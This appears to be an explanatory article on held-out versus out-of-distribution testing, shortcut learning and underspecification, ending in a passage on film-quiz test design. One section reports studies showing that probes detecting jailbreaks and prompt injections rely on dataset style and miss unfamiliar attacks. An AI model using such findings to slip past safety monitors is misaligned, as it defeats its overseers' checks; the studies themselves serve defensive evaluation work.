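# Held-out tests and out-of-distribution tests as measures of strong generalisation

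## What a held-out test measures and what it cannot show

A machine-learning model turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into the word "cat" or a jumbled list of numbers into a sorted one. In supervised learning, the setting for most of what follows, engineers give a learning algorithm many pairs of an input x and its correct label y, and the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until the outputs match the labels. They then test the model on pairs that the algorithm did not use. In a *held-out test*, those pairs come from the same source as the training data. In an *out-of-distribution test* (OOD test), they differ systematically from the training data, for example because the photographs come from another country or the lists are longer.

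The held-out test is the field's standard measure. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) describes several decades of rapid advances as relying heavily on test accuracy. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, traces the practice to "one simple trick": split the data in two, allow anything on the training part, and rank models on the rest. This measures very well how often a model will be right on more data of the same kind, but it does not show whether the model has learned the rule its makers intended.

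### Splitting the data

Statisticians treat a data set as a finite sample from a *distribution*, P(x, y), which assigns a probability to every possible pair. In a distribution of farm photographs, cows on grass would have a high probability and cows on a beach a very low one. Standard theory assumes that the sample is *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), meaning that no draw affects the next and every draw comes from the same P. This is a strong assumption. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* gives stock prices as a case where independence fails, because people who have seen earlier prices change their behaviour, which changes later prices.

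Engineers use a random split so that the training and test data come from the same distribution. Before training, they shuffle the examples they have collected and set some aside, perhaps a fifth. Because chance decides where each example goes, both parts share the collection's regularities, including accidental ones. If every cow in the collection stands on grass, so does every cow in the held-out part.

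Researchers hold out some labelled pairs to detect overfitting. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) calls supervised learning "severely underdetermined" because a finite set of labelled pairs has to single out one function from a huge space of candidates, some of which fit the training pairs and little else. The extreme case is a lookup table that stores every training pair and guesses on anything new. It scores 100% on the training data but is useless for prediction. A model *overfits* to the extent that its success on the training pairs fails to carry over to fresh pairs from P, such as the held-out ones.

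### What the score guarantees

Suppose training is over and the model is fixed. Its true accuracy on P, written a, is the probability that it labels a fresh pair from P correctly. Nobody can compute a directly, because nobody has the whole of P. A tester can only draw n fresh pairs and count the share â that the model gets right. Each pair adds a 1 for a correct answer or a 0 for a wrong one. These numbers are independent of one another, and their expected value is a. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how far their average can stray:

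Pr(|â − a| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

The left side is the probability that the measured accuracy misses the true one by t or more. Setting the right side to 0.05 and solving for t gives

t = √( ln(2/0.05) / (2n) ).

With 95% confidence, the measured accuracy of a fixed model lies within 13.6 percentage points of its true accuracy on P for 100 test items, within 4.3 points for 1,000 items, and within about 1.4 points for 10,000 items. These margins don't depend on the size of the network, the difficulty of the task or the shape of P.

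Training accuracy has no such guarantee. The algorithm chose the model because it fits the training pairs, so the 1s and 0s for those pairs are no longer independent draws with expected value a. *Testing for Overfitting* bases a diagnostic on this. If the training and held-out averages were both reliable estimates of a, they would have to be close, so a gap wider than the inequalities allow is a sign of overfitting or of a difference between the two distributions.

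The model must also be fixed independently of the held-out data. In *The reusable holdout*, a post on Google's policy blog, Hardt (2015) warned that a finding in one sample may not hold in the population it came from. A team that tests k models, all settled in advance, can allow for this by replacing ln(2/0.05) with ln(2k/0.05). For 1,000 models and 10,000 items, the margin grows only to 2.3 points. But teams in competitions usually see a score, change the model and try again, and Hardt explains that even one such change makes the model depend on the held-out data. The public score can then keep rising while the true performance stays the same.

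Even when every condition is met, the guarantee covers only P. Suppose one kind of input makes up one in 10,000 draws from P. A model that gets every such input wrong loses 0.01 points of accuracy, far less than the 1.4-point margin, and a test of 10,000 items will contain about one example. On a distribution Q where half the inputs are of that kind, the model's accuracy drops to about 50%, even though the held-out score correctly estimated its accuracy on P. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) makes the same distinction, calling a problem in-distribution when the process that generates the test examples is indistinguishable from the one that generated the training examples, and out-of-distribution otherwise.

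### Stars and moons

Two rules can agree on every input that P produces and still differ on other inputs. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They generated 4,000 training images of 200 by 200 pixels, half showing a star and half a moon. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter of the image, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. They then trained a neural network with three fully connected layers on these images.

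The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and also did well on new images made the same way. The researchers then made 2,000 images in which either shape could appear anywhere. Accuracy fell to 51.0%, which is indistinguishable from chance for a test of that size (the Hoeffding margin is 3 points). The network had learned to classify the images by the position of the objects instead of their shape.

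Nothing in the training data contradicted this. Geirhos and colleagues point out at least three rules that solve the task: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. People choose shape without thinking, so shape is the *intended solution*, the decision rule that the designers want the model to learn. Location and pixel count are *shortcuts*, rules that score well on training and held-out data but fail when the data shift. The table compares the three rules on a held-out test and two shifted tests. In each shifted test, only the named property varies at random, and the other regularities stay as they were in training.

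| Decision rule | Held-out test | Location randomised | Size randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape (intended) | correct | correct | correct |
| Number of white pixels | correct | correct | about chance |
| Location | correct | about chance | correct |

All three rules have the same score in the held-out column, and a larger held-out test would only measure that score more precisely. Randomising the location exposes the location rule because location no longer goes with the label. Randomising the size exposes the pixel-count rule for the same reason. Both tests are needed to single out the shape rule, and they single it out only among these three candidates.

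In the same experiment, Geirhos and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image and, in their version, averages the results over all positions before classifying the image. This design makes it very hard to use location, and the network scored 100% on both the training images and the images with randomised location. But a network that measured the amount of white would also have scored 100% on both sets, as the table shows, so these scores don't establish that the network had learned shape. The researchers ran the location test but not the size test, so their results rule out reliance on location but not on the amount of white.

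Animals can also pass a test by using a cue the experimenters did not intend. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story, from a private communication, about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences of colour, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent ability to tell the colours apart disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

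### A nested set of rules

Geirhos and colleagues draw a general taxonomy of decision rules from the toy example, best pictured as nested regions. The outermost region contains all possible decision rules, most of which are useless. One example is "answer *star* whenever there is a white pixel", which fails even on the training data because both kinds of image contain white pixels.

Some rules that solve the training set rely on overfitting features and fail on a held-out test, as a lookup table does. A smaller set of rules solves both the training set and the held-out test. Benchmark leaderboards reward the rules in this set, which includes shortcuts as well as the intended solution. A still smaller set, which contains the intended solution, also passes the out-of-distribution tests.

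A training score can show that a model is in the second region, and a held-out score can show that it is in the third, but even a perfect held-out score cannot narrow its position further. Researchers call this *underspecification*, meaning that several rules fit both the training and held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. The version of the paper that Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* adds several OOD tests to the picture. Each rules out a different part of the shortcut region, and the intended solution passes all the *relevant* ones. The picture also marks the rules that a given type of model can learn as a separate patch. These patches differ between two types of model, much as the convolutional network and the fully connected one differed over location.

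One weakness of the taxonomy, which its makers admit, is that the choice of intended rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". Everybody agrees on the intended rule for stars and moons, but for harder problems nobody can write it down, which is why people turned to machine learning in the first place. A model that relies on a shortcut also still generalises. The location network generalised flawlessly to every new image that kept the old layout, but this was not the kind of generalisation anybody wanted.

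### Weak and strong generalisation

*Weak generalisation* is good performance on new examples from the training distribution. *Strong generalisation* is good performance from using the intended rule on examples where regularities of the training data no longer hold. These senses of the terms go back to *Shortcuts*, a 2020 essay in The Gradient. Jacobsen, Geirhos and Michaelis wrote there that testing on the training distribution requires "only a weak form of generalization", while people want strong generalisation that roughly matches their intuitions.

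The term "strong generalisation" has an older and less demanding meaning in research on recommender systems. For the weak test in *Modeling User Rating Profiles For Collaborative Filtering*, Marlin (2003) hid one rating from each user, trained the model on the remaining ratings and tested its prediction of the hidden one. For what Marlin called a stronger form of generalisation, the model had to predict ratings for users who were not in the training data. In the larger of two collections of film ratings, this meant training on 30,000 users and testing on 5,000 new ones. One of the models in the comparison could not be tested this way because it had no principled way of handling a new user.

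Marlin assigned users to training and test at random, though, so the new users came from the same population as the old. This made it a held-out test in which the units were people instead of ratings. The distinction is still useful in practice. *Where Do We Go From Here?* (2022) found that the overwhelming majority of recommender systems are evaluated only with the weak test, although new users appear on 94% of days in almost all the data sets it examined. It proposes the terms "transductive" and "user-inductive" learning, which would at least remove the ambiguity.

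Work on neural networks that learn algorithms comes much closer to the sense of strong generalisation used here. Li, Gimeno and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs*, define it as "correctness beyond the training distribution". They trained a network to sort lists of 10 to 20 numbers by swapping pairs of elements, and gave it comparisons between all the elements at every step. Tested on 100 random lists of each size, it sorted all the lists of 10 and 20, but only 72% of the lists of 5, which ought to be easier, and none of the lists of 40, 50 or 1,000. A test on lists held out at random from the training data would have given this network a perfect score.

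*Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (2017) had already hypothesised that failures of this type occur because the network comes to depend on features of the training examples, such as their length, that have nothing to do with the program it should learn. Li and colleagues removed the opportunity for this by showing their second network only a few positions in the list at a time and how the neighbouring elements compared, so its input was the same size for any list. It sorted all the test lists, including those of 1,000 numbers.

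Passing one out-of-distribution test does not establish strong generalisation. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016) reports networks that made no errors on inputs much longer than those in training when the digits were random, but failed on inputs with a regular structure. Success on longer inputs was no evidence about structured inputs, which are a different shift from the training data.

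"Weak" and "strong" are also terms in learning theory, where they describe how well a method can learn rather than how widely a model's rule holds. *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning* (2021) gives the classical definitions, in which weak learnability means doing better than chance and strong learnability means doing arbitrarily well given enough data. Both assume that the training and test distributions are the same. The paper then defines out-of-distribution versions of each.

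*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) grades generalisation on a scale rather than dividing it into two kinds. The lowest level is no generalisation, as in a program that plays noughts and crosses by running through every position. *Local generalisation* means handling new points from a known distribution, for one task or a well-defined set of tasks, after training on a dense sample of that distribution. *Broad generalisation* covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen. Chollet's example is a robot that can walk into any kitchen and make coffee. *Extreme generalisation* extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

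Weak generalisation falls within the local step of Chollet's scale. Strong generalisation is harder to place. Moving the stars around the canvas breaks a regularity of the training data, so success there counts as strong, but it is still one small task and Chollet would hardly call it broad. The scale measures how much is new, while the weak–strong distinction depends on whether the new material separates the intended rule from the others. A test can therefore contain much that is new and still test only weak generalisation. Chollet makes this complaint about benchmarks that try game-playing systems on unseen levels, since the levels are fresh samples from a known distribution.

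Chollet also distinguishes *system-centric* generalisation, which is handling situations new to the system, from *developer-aware* generalisation, which is handling situations new to both the system and its developers. For example, the sorting network coped with lists 50 times longer than any in its training, but some of that generalisation came from its designers, who knew that familiar sorting methods work by comparing neighbours and gave the network an interface to match.

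### Kinds of shift

A *distribution shift* is any difference between the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. Any joint distribution can be factored in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y), where P(y|x) is the probability of a label given the input. Researchers classify shifts by which of these factors changes, and in the first two standard types the other factor in the same product stays fixed.

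| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) ≠ Q(x) | P(y\|x) = Q(y\|x) | Training on photographs of cats and dogs, testing on cartoons |
| Label shift | P(y) ≠ Q(y) | P(x\|y) = Q(x\|y) | A disease becomes more common, its symptoms stay the same |
| Concept shift | P(y\|x) ≠ Q(y\|x) | often P(x) | Psychiatrists revise the criteria for a diagnosis |

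The cartoon example comes from 1Cademy's *Covariate Shift*, a page on a study site that restates the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*. The textbook's *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains that label shift suits medicine because diseases cause symptoms, so it is natural to assume that each disease's symptoms stay the same while its frequency changes. 1Cademy's *Concept Shift* gives changing diagnoses and regional American words for soft drinks, such as "pop" and "soda", as examples of concept shift.

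A held-out test can still be partly useful after a shift if one can assume what type of shift occurred. *Distribution Shift*, a set of University of Pennsylvania lecture notes, shows that under label shift one can reweight old data by the new label frequencies. For example, a diagnostic model that recognises 95% of the sick and 80% of the healthy on held-out data would have an accuracy of 87.5% with equal numbers of both. If only 5% of patients are sick, its predicted accuracy under label shift is 0.05 × 95% + 0.95 × 80%, or about 80.8%, with no new test. This prediction depends on the assumption that the symptoms within each group have stayed the same.

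Another division is more informative about shortcuts. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (Hu, Sang and colleagues, 2021) separates the features that determine the label from irrelevant ones, such as the background behind a cat or dog. In a *marginal* shift, the irrelevant features take new values. For example, the training photographs show animals in cages and at home, and the test adds grass and snow. In a *conditional* shift, the values stay the same but their link with the label changes. For example, all the training cats were indoors and all the dogs outdoors, but the test breaks that pattern. The star-and-moon test is a conditional shift because it removes the link between location and label. Taken over whole images, it is also a covariate shift, since a star is still labelled a star.

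Conditional shifts lowered accuracy far more than marginal shifts did when Hu and colleagues trained six image networks to tell men from women in photographs, with hair colour as the irrelevant feature. Under a marginal shift, average accuracy fell from 97.9% on held-out data to 87.8%. Under a conditional shift, it fell from 99.1% to 28.3%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. On coloured handwritten digits, where colour was the irrelevant feature, a conditional shift lowered average accuracy from 97.6% to 0.3%. A network that scores so far below chance is following the shortcut quite consistently.

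### Why no model can handle every shift

No model can generalise to every distribution. 1Cademy's *Arbitrary Distribution Shift* describes a test in which the pictures of cats and dogs are unchanged but all the labels are swapped. No algorithm can tell from the pictures alone whether the labels have been swapped. A model with accuracy a on the original labels has accuracy 1 − a on the swapped ones, so every model averages 50% over the two.

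The star-and-moon example contains a milder, more realistic version of that test. If a test image has a star in the top left, where training had only moons, the shape rule labels it a star and the location rule labels it a moon. The training data support both answers equally, so whoever labels the test image decides which rule counts as generalising.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that assumptions about the type and degree of shift are unavoidable, because no model can generalise to data that bear no resemblance to its training data, and it is hard for one model to cope with even all reasonable shifts. They also describe a small synthetic example that can be worked out by hand. A variable x₁ has mean zero and variance E². The quantity to predict, y, is x₁ plus noise, also of variance E². A second variable, x₂, is y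 plus noise of variance 1. So x₁ is a cause of y, and x₂ is an effect of y. E represents the environment, which may change.

Let E = 1 in training. The best prediction from both numbers is their average, (x₁ + x₂)/2, which has a mean squared error of 0.5. Predicting y from x₁ alone gives an error of 1. A held-out test therefore ranks the average higher. If E then falls to 0.1, the average has an error of about 0.25 and x₁ alone has an error of 0.01, so the held-out test has selected the predictor whose error is now about 25 times larger.

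Which feature is reliable depends on which relationships the tester allows to change. In this family of shifts, where only E changes, causes are safe to rely on and effects are not. Suppose instead that E stays at 1 and the link between x₁ and y changes sign, so that y = −x₁ plus noise. The error of x₁ alone rises from 1 to 5, but a predictor fitted to x₂ alone keeps its error of 0.67, because x₂ still follows y as before.

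An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses a chosen family of shifts, and its score is evidence about that family. The shifts must preserve the intended answer. Geirhos and colleagues include a well-defined intended solution among their conditions for a good OOD test. Their example of a test without one is a model trained on natural photographs and tested on white noise. The shift is very large, but the test is not useful because white noise has no right answer.

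## How far held-out scores have misled

Engineers often assemble a large data set from several sources, such as hospitals, websites or earlier data sets. The sources tend to differ in how common each label is, and each leaves recognisable traces in its examples. A model can then score well by recognising an example's source and giving the label that is common there. A random split cannot expose this shortcut, because the source predicts the label equally well in the training and test sets.

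### Chest X-rays from three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, examined whether networks that detect pneumonia at one hospital also detect it at another. They collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. They trained convolutional networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and held out a fifth of the patients at each of these two hospitals for testing. They used the Indiana images only to test the networks at a new hospital.

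The measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). A network gives each image a score for pneumonia, and the AUC is the probability that a random image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random image without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Overfitting does not explain the drop, since the network had not seen either set of images. A better clue is its AUC on each hospital's held-out images alone, which was only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The pooled AUC can be higher than both because it also counts comparisons between patients from different hospitals, and the network can get many of those right without any medical knowledge.

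Zech and colleagues scored a rule that ignores the image and ranks patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate. Its AUC on the pooled test was 0.861. The published figures imply that about 92% of the pneumonia images in that test came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. So if each pneumonia image is paired with each image without pneumonia, about 74% of the pairs (0.92 × 0.80) have the pneumonia image from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, and the rule ranks these correctly. In about another 25%, both images come from the same hospital and the tie counts as half, which brings the total to about 0.86. By the same arithmetic, the trained network correctly ranked about 98% of the pairs from different hospitals, the same share as the hospital rule.

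The 0.931 is a correct estimate of how well the network ranks patients pooled from the two hospitals. But a doctor at Mount Sinai ranks only Mount Sinai patients, for whom the relevant figure is 0.805. Anyone with a pooled data set can run the hospital rule before training a model, since it needs only the label rate of each source.

A separate network, trained to name the hospital instead of the disease, was right on 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right. Cropping out the token would probably not have hidden which hospital an image came from, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

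This shows that a network *can* recognise the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network did so. To test that, the researchers varied the link between hospital and disease. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and trained a network on each group. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the split of cases between the two hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on held-out images | AUC in Indiana |
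|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the disease rates were equal, knowing the hospital did not help predict the disease, and the two scores were almost the same. As the difference in rates grew, the held-out score rose and the Indiana score fell. The network with the best held-out score had the lowest Indiana score. This reversal is unusual, since a higher held-out score often goes with a higher score on shifted data, but we should expect it when most of the gain in the held-out score comes from the shortcut.

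The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 images there showed pneumonia. The 95% interval for the lowest score runs from 0.552 to 0.730 and overlaps the interval for the balanced network. The networks trained on one hospital alone did significantly worse at the other training hospital, but not in Indiana, so only three of the study's five main comparisons showed a significant drop.

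The Indiana images may simply have been harder. Nobody trained a pneumonia network on them, so we don't know what score was achievable there. They all came from outpatients, while most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable scanners, which hospitals use for people too ill to go to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's labels also included pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. Still, the jointly trained network scored 0.815 in Indiana, which was higher than its score within either training hospital. Much of the fall from 0.931 therefore probably occurred because the 0.931 was inflated.

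Training and using a network at a single hospital does not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without a single error. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

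Large drops in performance at new hospitals are possible but not typical. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, found 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison of internal and external performance. External performance was 6% lower on average, with changes ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss, and 78% of the studies reported a drop of 10% or less. A held-out score alone does not show how much a new model's performance will change at a new hospital.

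### Fifty networks with the same score

In the X-ray study, the shortcut raised the held-out score. Held-out tests can also fail when the possible rules score equally well on them, which is called underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters by training the same kind of network repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed. The seed is a number that sets the network's starting values and the order in which it receives the examples. Engineers usually treat the choice of seed as arbitrary.

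*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, a plain-language account by D'Amour and Heller (2021), describes an experiment with 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. All 50 were almost equally accurate on the ordinary held-out photographs. The researchers then tested them on ImageNet-C, which contains the same test photographs with added blur, pixelation and other damage. On some kinds of damage, the accuracies varied by orders of magnitude more than on the clean photographs. A network that did well on one kind of damage could do badly on another, so there was no single "good seed" to pick.

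More data did not remove the effect. The researchers repeated the experiment with 30 larger networks that had already been trained on about 300 million images. In these networks, the seed affected only the last stage of training, but the pattern of variation was similar.

The medical experiments used 10 networks for each of two tasks. In the first, networks looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. When D'Amour and colleagues tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, the results varied more between seeds than one would expect from the held-out scores. In the second, networks recognised skin conditions in photographs. Their overall accuracy was stable, but their accuracy for particular skin types depended on the seed. The skin result is less certain than the camera result, because laypeople with some training estimated the skin types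 from old photographs and may have made mistakes.

A hospital could therefore train two retina networks, find no difference between them on held-out images, and install the one that works worse on the hospital's next camera. If performance on new cameras matters, the test has to include images from a new camera. One network's score on those images is a poor guide to the score of another network from the same training procedure.

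This failure differs from the one in the X-ray study, where knowing the hospital improved the held-out score, so a network retrained with a new seed would still have scored better by using it. In the vision experiment, no link between source and label favoured one network over another, and the held-out test did not measure performance on blurred images or images from new cameras. Both failures result from the random split, and they can occur together. In models that predict acute kidney injury from health records, D'Amour and Heller found that the seed affected how much a model relied on signs of how the hospital operates instead of signs of the patient's physical state.

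The spread between seeds measures only how much the networks disagree. It does not show which rule each network follows, or whether images from the new camera are harder for all of them. A small spread also does not prove that the networks are safe, since 50 networks that all use the same shortcut would agree with one another.

### Malicious prompts from 18 datasets

The same problem affects a current safety measure for large language models. Companies that run these models want to detect harmful requests, *jailbreaks* (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) and *prompt injections* (instructions hidden in an email or web page that the model processes). One detector that needs little compute is a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the language model's internal activations as input. Developers usually train and test probes on a mixture of published datasets, and report nearly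 perfect results.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts range from ordinary business emails to tool calls with planted instructions. Fomin ran the language model Llama-3.1-8B on each prompt and recorded 4,096 numbers from its last layer at the end of the user's message. The main probe, a logistic regression, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability that the prompt is malicious.

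After Fomin merged two datasets that shared a purpose, six of the remaining 17 were entirely malicious and five were entirely benign. A probe that recognises which of those 11 datasets a prompt came from can label every one of their prompts correctly. On a random split, the rule "formatted like a business email" then works as well as "contains no attack".

Fomin's alternative is *leave-one-dataset-out* testing. With K datasets D₁ to D_K, the tester

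1. sets aside one dataset, Dᵢ, completely,
2. trains a new probe on the other K − 1 datasets,
3. tests this probe on Dᵢ, and
4. repeats the procedure until every dataset has been the test set once.

No probe is trained on examples from the dataset it has to classify. Researchers had already used this procedure with other kinds of source, and some benchmarks include it, but researchers studying malicious prompts had not adopted it.

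The Llama probe had an AUC of 0.997 on held-out prompts from datasets that were also in training, and 0.912 with leave-one-dataset-out testing. The share of malicious–benign pairs it put in the wrong order therefore rose from 0.3% to 8.8%, almost thirty times as many. Fomin also compared four language models, using *cross-validation* for the ordinary score, which splits the pooled data at random into five parts and uses each part once as the held-out set.

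| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The models' ordinary scores differ by at most 0.003, and the model with the largest gap has the same ordinary score as one with a smaller gap. Results on single datasets are even harder to predict. Six datasets came with official test sets, so Fomin could compare the Llama probe's accuracy on each one with and without that dataset's examples in training. Leaving them out lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 96.7% on one dataset and from 94.5% to 69.1% on another. (The two figures for each dataset come from different samples of its prompts, so the drops are approximate.) On InjecAgent, a dataset of injections planted in the output of software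 tools, the probe caught 98.9% of attacks with Llama's activations and none with those of the smallest Qwen model.

### What the gap consists of

The difficulty of some datasets probably doesn't explain the gap, since the same method scored 94.5% on one dataset when its training included examples from that dataset and 69.1% without them. But withholding a dataset removes both any advantage from recognising it and relevant lessons about that kind of attack.

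Another of Fomin's tests shows how much related data can help. When Fomin withheld the two datasets of plainly harmful requests one at a time, accuracy on the withheld dataset averaged 71.1%, but it dropped to 44.6% when Fomin withheld both. The scores don't show whether the dataset left in training taught the probe something real about harmful requests or shared a style with the withheld one.

Part of the drop in the pooled AUC may also come from differences in scale between probes. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains a different probe for each held-out dataset, and the best threshold for calling a prompt malicious ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. A score of 0.4 can therefore be above the best threshold in one round and below it in another, so pooling the rounds puts some pairs of prompts in the wrong order. Differences in scale cannot explain the whole drop, because the AUC was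 as low as 0.655 even within single mixed datasets.

The probe's input contained enough information to identify the dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained a second classifier to name the dataset, and it was right 89.1% of the time on the Llama activations and 96.6% of the time on a version of the activations broken down into more interpretable features, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The same kind of check is used in medicine. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) keeps its image model and data preparation unchanged and replaces the labels "normal" and "abnormal" with the name of the source dataset.

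Such a check is only a warning sign. As *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out, a model's internal features can reveal the scanner or hospital even if its diagnoses don't depend on that information. In Fomin's study, 14 of the 50 most influential interpretable features lost at least half of their weight when one of the datasets was left out of training, which suggested that they were shortcuts. But deleting all 14 changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features took over, and Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. The study also had no experiment like the X-ray one, which varied only the disease rates.

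Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, came closer to such an experiment with similar probes. They trained each probe on one malicious and one benign dataset. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from those datasets, but between 0% and 43.4% on malicious prompts from two other datasets. Each training set was much narrower than Fomin's, which probably explains why accuracy fell so much further. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the held-out prompts, with most exceeding 95%, so a classifier could pass the held-out test with very little understanding of harm.

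Wang and colleagues then made malicious prompts harmless while keeping their form, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the new prompts as benign. When the researchers paraphrased these harmless prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Since the content was harmless both times, the phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms. This is good evidence that these probes had learned how attack datasets word their prompts, and it makes a similar explanation for at least part of Fomin's gap more plausible.

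### Remedies that did not close the gap

If a model relies on its source, an obvious remedy is to take the information about the source away. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama and one on Gemma:

- *Adversarial training* teaches the classifier to use features from which a second classifier cannot name the dataset. It raised the overall leave-one-dataset-out result by 0.4 points, but with large swings between datasets and between runs.
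- Three ways of reweighting the training prompts, two by the size of their dataset and one by the category of attack, lowered the result by 0.5 to 1.0 points.
- Balancing malicious and benign prompts made practically no difference.
- Deleting the 22 features that looked like shortcuts in Gemma raised the result by 0.7 points.
- *Subspace projection* removes from the activations the 16 directions that best predict the dataset. It lowered the result by 1.75 points.

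The failure of the last remedy is the most informative. Removing the directions that identify the dataset raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one dataset of email attacks and lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed the result by only 0.02 points on average, so the directions that identify the dataset must also carry information about whether a prompt is malicious. Fomin tuned the remedies reasonably but not exhaustively, so better settings may exist.

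Source and meaning can sometimes be separated. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes a similar intervention on a model for tissue images, which lowered the AUC for recognising the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, but the AUC for recognising disease only from 0.982 to 0.961. How well the two can be separated seems to depend on the data and the model, and a team has to test this on sources it withheld from training.

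A newer approach changes the input instead of the probe. David and Fomin (2026, *Prompted to Discriminate*) added a short instruction after the user's message asking the language model to classify it, and read the activations at the end of that instruction. In leave-one-dataset-out tests on 13 benchmarks, this raised the average AUC by 3.8 points on a Llama model and 3.2 on a Gemma model, but by only 0.6 on a Qwen model that was already close to the maximum. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign", but an unrelated sentence about the ocean did not help on Llama. They present the method as a better detector for unfamiliar attacks and do not claim that it eliminates the gap.

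## Stating the ability, the intended solution and the likely shortcuts

The makers of an out-of-distribution test have to decide what they want the model to do, and what it might do instead, before they collect any data. Geirhos and colleagues say a good test must use data that differ clearly from the training data, have a well-defined intended solution, and be difficult for most current models.

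Requiring a clear shift excludes tests that only look new. Photographs taken next year on the same farm may come from nearly the same distribution as the old ones, so weak generalisation would be enough to pass. People can miss a real shift, so Geirhos and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell the two data sets apart. If it does no better than chance on fresh examples, the tester has no evidence of a shift. If it succeeds, the data differ, but perhaps only in something irrelevant, such as image compression. The tester still has to check that the difference breaks a link that a shortcut depends on.

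Requiring an intended solution excludes white noise and less obvious items with no right answer, such as a photograph too blurred for anyone to identify or an unsolvable puzzle.

Requiring tests to be difficult saves researchers time, since most conceivable tests are uninteresting. But a test that every model passes can still be valid. For example, a hospital that has bought a new scanner wants to know whether its neural network still works, and a test that confirms this is useful.

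### Writing the specification

A tester can list on one page the ability claimed for the model, the rule a model must follow to count as having it, the rival rules, and the score each rule would get. Suppose a quiz about films offers five possible answers to each question. The claim is that the model can follow a story on screen, and the intended rule is to choose the answer that the film's events support. A model could instead choose the answer that sounds most likely, choose the longest one (quiz writers tend to add detail to the correct answer), or recall a plot summary from its training data.

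The tester could separate these rules by using unreleased films in groups of five. The films in each group share one question, such as "Why does the main character leave town?", and the same five answers, each right for exactly one film. A rule that ignores the film then gives the same answer five times and is right once.

| Rule | Ordinary quiz | Unreleased films in groups of five |
|---|---|---|
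| Follow the events of the film | near 100% | near 100% |
| Choose the likeliest-sounding answer | probably well above 20% | 20% |
| Choose the longest answer | probably above 20% | 20% |
| Recall a plot summary | high for famous films | about 20% |

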